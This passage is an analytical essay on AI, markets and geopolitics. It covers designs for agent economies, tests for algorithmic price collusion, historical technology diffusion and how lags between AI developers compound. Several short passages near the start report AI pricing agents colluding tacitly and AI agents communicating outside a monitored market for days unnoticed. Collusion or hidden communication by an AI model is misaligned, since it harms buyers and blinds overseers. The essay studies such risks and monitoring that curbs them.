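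Other researchers would keep the agents but design the markets where they trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposes markets partly separated from the human economy, so that trouble among agents would spread less easily. Auctions could divide scarce resources, and each user's agent might start with an equal budget, so that people with better agents could not simply outbid everyone else. Agents would also need verifiable identities and reputations. These measures could give buyers better information and make promises easier to enforce. They would do less to prevent tacit collusion, which can arise even between agents with good reputations.

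Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators prevent collusion by testing pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them. A regulator could repeat the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, forcing one program to cut its price and seeing whether the other punishes it. Clark and Ershov also discuss banning particular pricing rules, but this would be harder with a language model because its code contains no pricing rule for a regulator to read. Testing would still work, but the regulator would have to test the model together with its instructions, since changing one sentence in them can raise prices.

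*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents sold goods in a simulated market under public rules, while a separate system watched for signs of collusion and imposed penalties as they traded. Severe collusion fell from half of the runs to about 6%. Simply telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. The result is encouraging, but the researchers controlled the whole market and could see every trade. Real agents might also communicate outside the market, as OpenAI's agents did for days before anyone understood what was happening.

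## Will advanced AI spread as industrial technologies did?

The number of firms and states that can compete in advanced AI depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first makers. Diffusion happens both when other makers learn to build the technology and when users learn to put it to work. American workshops were running British-style spinning machines about twenty years after their invention, but American factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of the electric motor. Chatham House makes a similar distinction for AI, and expects China and some smaller countries to do better at spreading and applying AI than at building the best models.

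### Why general-purpose technologies pay off late

A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the economic historians David and Wright (1999) list four features that economists look for: the technology has a lot of room to improve, has many uses, goes into many products and processes, and makes other technologies more valuable. Much of the benefit therefore comes from what users invent with it.

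AI seems to have all four features, but we can predict little from the label alone. David and Wright worry that economists have applied it to too many things, including waterwheels, lasers and the factory system. The electric motor is more informative because there are good records of how factories used it.

Before electricity, a factory usually had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, a single breakdown could stop a whole room, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts.

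American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. For years, most of them put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor. In the 1920s, many put a motor on every machine, which let them remove the shafts, build on one floor and arrange machines in the order of the work.

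The table divides Atack and Bateman's figures for the power of electric motors, given in *Power in manufacturing*, by Devine's totals for the power of all factory machinery. The productivity figures also come from Devine.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
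| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

By 1919 motors supplied more than half the power, yet output per hour had risen only 12% over the previous ten years. It rose 72% over the next ten. David (1990) writes that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric generators "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", adapting the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers.

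David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. Electricity was expensive until large power stations brought the price down, mostly after 1914. Factory owners also had buildings and steam engines that were still usable, and it didn't pay to scrap them. A motor added to an old factory saved some fuel, but most of the gains required a new factory, and few owners built one until the investment boom of the 1920s.

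Higher wages, as well as electricity, contributed to that boom in productivity. War and new laws had cut immigration, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each worker. The electric motor is good evidence that a technology can spread for decades before it greatly raises productivity, but the length of the delay depended on wages, prices and investment, which could be quite different for AI.

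### How long technologies take to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 166 countries adopted each of 15 technologies over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

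Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so researchers infer the date from how its use grew afterward. Use tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly. A country where use is still growing quickly therefore probably started later than one where growth has slowed.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. They also estimated how much developing countries use each technology once they have it.

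| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Intensity of use in developing countries, compared with advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

People can use AI through the phones and internet connections they already have, so access should spread even faster than access to the internet did. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that roughly one person in ten was using large AI models, just over three years after the release of ChatGPT.

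Intensity of use has caught up much less reliably. Across all 31 technologies, developing countries use what they have adopted only about 53% as intensively as advanced countries do. Fink and colleagues see signs of convergence in mobile networks, but their mobile figures measure how many people a network covers, not how much those people use it. The results for computers and the internet are probably a better guide to AI. A country could have access to AI within months and still, for decades, use it much less than the United States does.

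The estimates are also rough. Fink and colleagues discarded 43% of their country-technology pairs because the results were implausible or imprecise, and their data covered few countries for some of the newest technologies.

### Britain's export bans

Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself. From 1718 the law punished people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and workers who stayed abroad after a warning could lose their property and their rights as British subjects. In 1774 Parliament also banned the export of textile machinery, and it later extended the ban to other kinds of machines and tools.

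Samuel Slater had been an apprentice at a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines. In 1789 he sailed to New York without telling anyone his trade. Merchants in Rhode Island had bought spinning machines but could not make them work well. Slater built new ones, largely from memory, and had a mill running by the end of 1790. Two decades later the Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills and memorised what he could of the power loom. He and a mechanic, Paul Moody, had a working version in Massachusetts by 1814. William Cockerill, another British emigrant, was already building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium for competitors of British manufacturers.

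Smugglers also shipped machines in pieces that customs officers could not easily recognise. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. By then several countries could build their own machines.

The bans may have slowed Britain's rivals a little, but they probably don't explain why its lead lasted so long. In the mid-nineteenth century, long after Slater and Lowell, Britain still made about half the world's iron. It had cheap coal, capital, and thousands of mechanics who could repair and improve machines. The Rhode Island merchants' trouble with their first machines shows how much a buyer needed someone like Slater.

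American controls on chip exports resemble the British ban on exporting machinery. AI Frontiers argues that such controls on a general-purpose technology only buy time before competitors catch up, and that the leader should decide how to use that time. The British case supports this, but the chip controls could last longer than the machinery ban did, because a good mechanic could build a spinning machine in an ordinary workshop, whereas hardly anyone can make an advanced chip. Trained models could spread more easily than spinning machines did, since an open-weight model works as soon as someone downloads it onto suitable chips, without someone like Slater to reproduce it.

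### Does the country that uses a technology most widely win?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Ding argues that the countries that gained most spread a general-purpose technology across their whole economy, whereas many scholars think a country becomes a leading power by dominating the newest industries. To spread a technology this widely, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local uses, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

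*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises Ding's cases. Germany had outstanding chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States applied basic chemical processes across more industries. The United States also spread machine tools widely, which let factories make standard, interchangeable parts. Chang Che noted in a *New Yorker* review of Ding's book that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

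Japan in the 1980s is a harder test for the theory that new industries decide who leads. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake their own, but it never did. Ding finds that computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy than through Japan's, and the United States then had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

This is good evidence that leading a few important industries is not enough. It is weaker evidence that diffusion made the difference, because Japan had other problems. Its property and share prices collapsed after 1989. It also had only about half as many people as the United States, so to match America's total output, it would have needed about twice the output per person. David Kang, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up but China is.

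Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technology will prove general-purpose. The American economy, for example, overtook Britain's in total size in the 1870s, when no factory had an electric motor. Electricity came too late to explain the change, so Ding relies mainly on machine tools. He may be right, but someone looking for the decisive technology in 1890 could easily have chosen electricity.

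Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to adopt AI widely, because it has more software engineers spread across its economy and its firms have taken up information technology faster. Cheap open-weight models could help Chinese firms catch up, but American firms can use them too. The models would help China more than the United States only if price was holding Chinese firms back more than a shortage of skills. Ding's book was published in 2024, before Chinese developers released many of their best open-weight models.

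### How far behind are other AI makers?

AI has so far spread among makers much faster than industrial machinery did. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from about four months to fourteen. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The two estimates cover different groups, because although many of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, the American firm Meta made several of the earlier ones.

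AI developers can catch up quickly because researchers publish ideas and change employers, and because developers can train their models on a better model's answers. Rivals also learn from seeing that a new capability is possible. By contrast, a mechanic who had heard about the power loom still needed to see one before he could build his own.

These lags may understate the real gap. They compare models that the public can use, so if a leading firm keeps a better model to itself for three months, its rivals are three months further behind than they appear. Developers can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests.

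A country that can run an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer changes its mind about sharing it, but the country may not be able to build the next one. AI Frontiers points out that open-weight models could be good enough for most business uses and many military ones, including logistics and maintenance. If so, a country that is not a pole in AI might still be hard to coerce.

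### How quickly are firms using AI?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms about AI. In September 2023 about 4% said they had recently used it to produce goods or services, and two years later about 10% did. The Bureau then broadened the question to include use in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and about 18% of firms reported using AI at the end of 2025.

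AI's early growth looks roughly twice as fast as that of electric motors, which went from 5% of American factory power in 1899 to about 12% in 1904. But the AI figures measure how many firms use AI, not how much they use it. A firm in which one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. An equivalent count for electricity would include every factory with at least one motor, even if steam supplied almost all its power.

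Pruet and colleagues suggest that firms may be using AI as factories first used motors, to replace something in the old arrangement. They also interviewed national security officials, who often said that how much armies gained from AI would depend on adoption. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. A country with slightly worse models but a more adaptable army could therefore be stronger than its rival.

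### Is AI a normal technology?

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and adoption, and they expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital has to test a system on its own patients, train its staff, and decide who is responsible for errors, however quickly developers improve the model. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

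Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved using it. Fink and colleagues found a similar pattern between countries, where access spreads well before intensive use. AI systems can do much longer tasks now than at the time of the survey, so the share of hours has probably risen.

The opposing view is that AI could carry out its own adoption. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers so fast that its own replication could drive its diffusion. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI agent might study how an office works, write the software it needs, and take over one job at a time, much as a new employee would.

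How much this would help depends on which steps of adoption take the longest. Suppose an industry needs 20 years to adopt AI fully, with eight spent on software and training and 12 on replacing equipment, changing regulations and winning customers' trust. If AI does the software and training ten times as fast, adoption still takes 12.8 years. To shorten it much further, AI would have to speed up the other steps too, for example by designing equipment that is cheaper to install. Changing the law would still require people's agreement, even if they only agreed to delegate the decision to AI.

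Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI will spread slowly through hospitals, courts and power stations. Their argument is less reassuring about AI research, because a developer doesn't need its customers' permission to use AI in its own laboratory. Developers can also test code quickly, whereas a self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI research has bottlenecks too, and that past methods eventually stopped producing large gains. Computing power is one bottleneck, since even an excellent researcher has to wait for experiments to run.

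Both views can therefore be partly right. AI could take decades to spread among users while one developer pulled far ahead of the others in a year. That lead would not necessarily make the developer powerful. A more capable model could help it find flaws in other countries' software almost at once, but the developer would need factories, workers and time to build a better army.

### What a lag is worth

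A lag in months says little about the difference in capability until we know how fast capability is growing. Suppose we measure an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of skilled human work, as METR does. The gap between the leader and a follower is

gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If the follower is four months behind and capability doubles every four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(4/4) = 2. When the leader's model can do a 16-hour task, the follower's can do an eight-hour one. If capability doubles every month, the same lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(4/1) = 16, and the follower's model can do only a one-hour task.

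| Lag | Gap if capability doubles every four months | Every two months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

Suppose two developers are four months apart and both are doubling every four months. The leader then automates its research and starts to double every month. The follower keeps the old pace until it reaches the same point four months later.

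| Months since the leader automated its research | Gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 16 |

After that, both double every month and the leader's level stays at 16 times the follower's. The follower reaches each level four months after the leader throughout, so a government tracking only the lag would see no change. A shift in power this fast could also tempt the weaker side to attack.

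The calculation leaves out that rivals might copy the leader's methods or steal its models, and that progress may slow as the easiest improvements run out. Either could narrow the gap. A model that can handle tasks 16 times as long also need not give the leader 16 times as much power. If the weaker model can already run a country's air defences well, a better one may add little. But the leader might widen the gap further by sabotaging its rivals' research or buying most of the new chips.

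### How many poles?

If AI capability keeps doubling every few months or more slowly, and lags between developers stay about as short as they have been, several developers should remain fairly close, including a few American firms and probably one or more Chinese ones. But if one developer automates its research and its capability then doubles every month, a lead of a few months could put it so far ahead that it becomes the only pole among developers, at least until progress slows.

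Wider use of AI would not necessarily create more poles of power. A country that built power stations in 1920 could keep generating electricity after a quarrel with the country that had sold it the equipment, but one that rents AI over the internet could lose access within hours. Running an open-weight model on its own chips would be safer, though the model would gradually fall behind newer ones and the chips would eventually need replacing.

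Industrial technology produced several great powers. By 1900 Britain, Germany, the United States, France, Russia and Japan all had modern industries, though of very unequal size. It also opened an enormous gap between these countries and most others. According to rough estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, China and India together made about 57% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 8% in 1900. Pruet and colleagues cite the historian Daniel Headrick, who showed how steamships and quinine, a medicine for malaria, extended the reach of European armies. The colonial conquests that followed took place while power was divided among several industrial states.

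Industrial technologies took a long time to spread, but economies also grew slowly. If output grows by 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years, so a country 60 years ahead of another produces about 3.3 times as much (2^(60/35)). An AI developer that is seven months behind faces about the same gap if capability, measured by the length of tasks a system can complete, doubles every four months. The comparison is loose because task length and economic output are very different measures, but a delay of a few months, which a nineteenth-century government would hardly have noticed, could matter a great deal in AI.

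Japan industrialized late and still became a great power. It had no modern industry when American steamships arrived in 1853. After 1868 its government hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and bought machinery. In 1905 Japan defeated Russia with a fleet whose battleships came mostly from British shipyards. British firms were by then willing to sell their best technology, and that technology was improving slowly enough for Japan to learn to build its own. A country that starts late in AI would need a leading power willing to sell it advanced chips and models, and enough time to learn how to make them.
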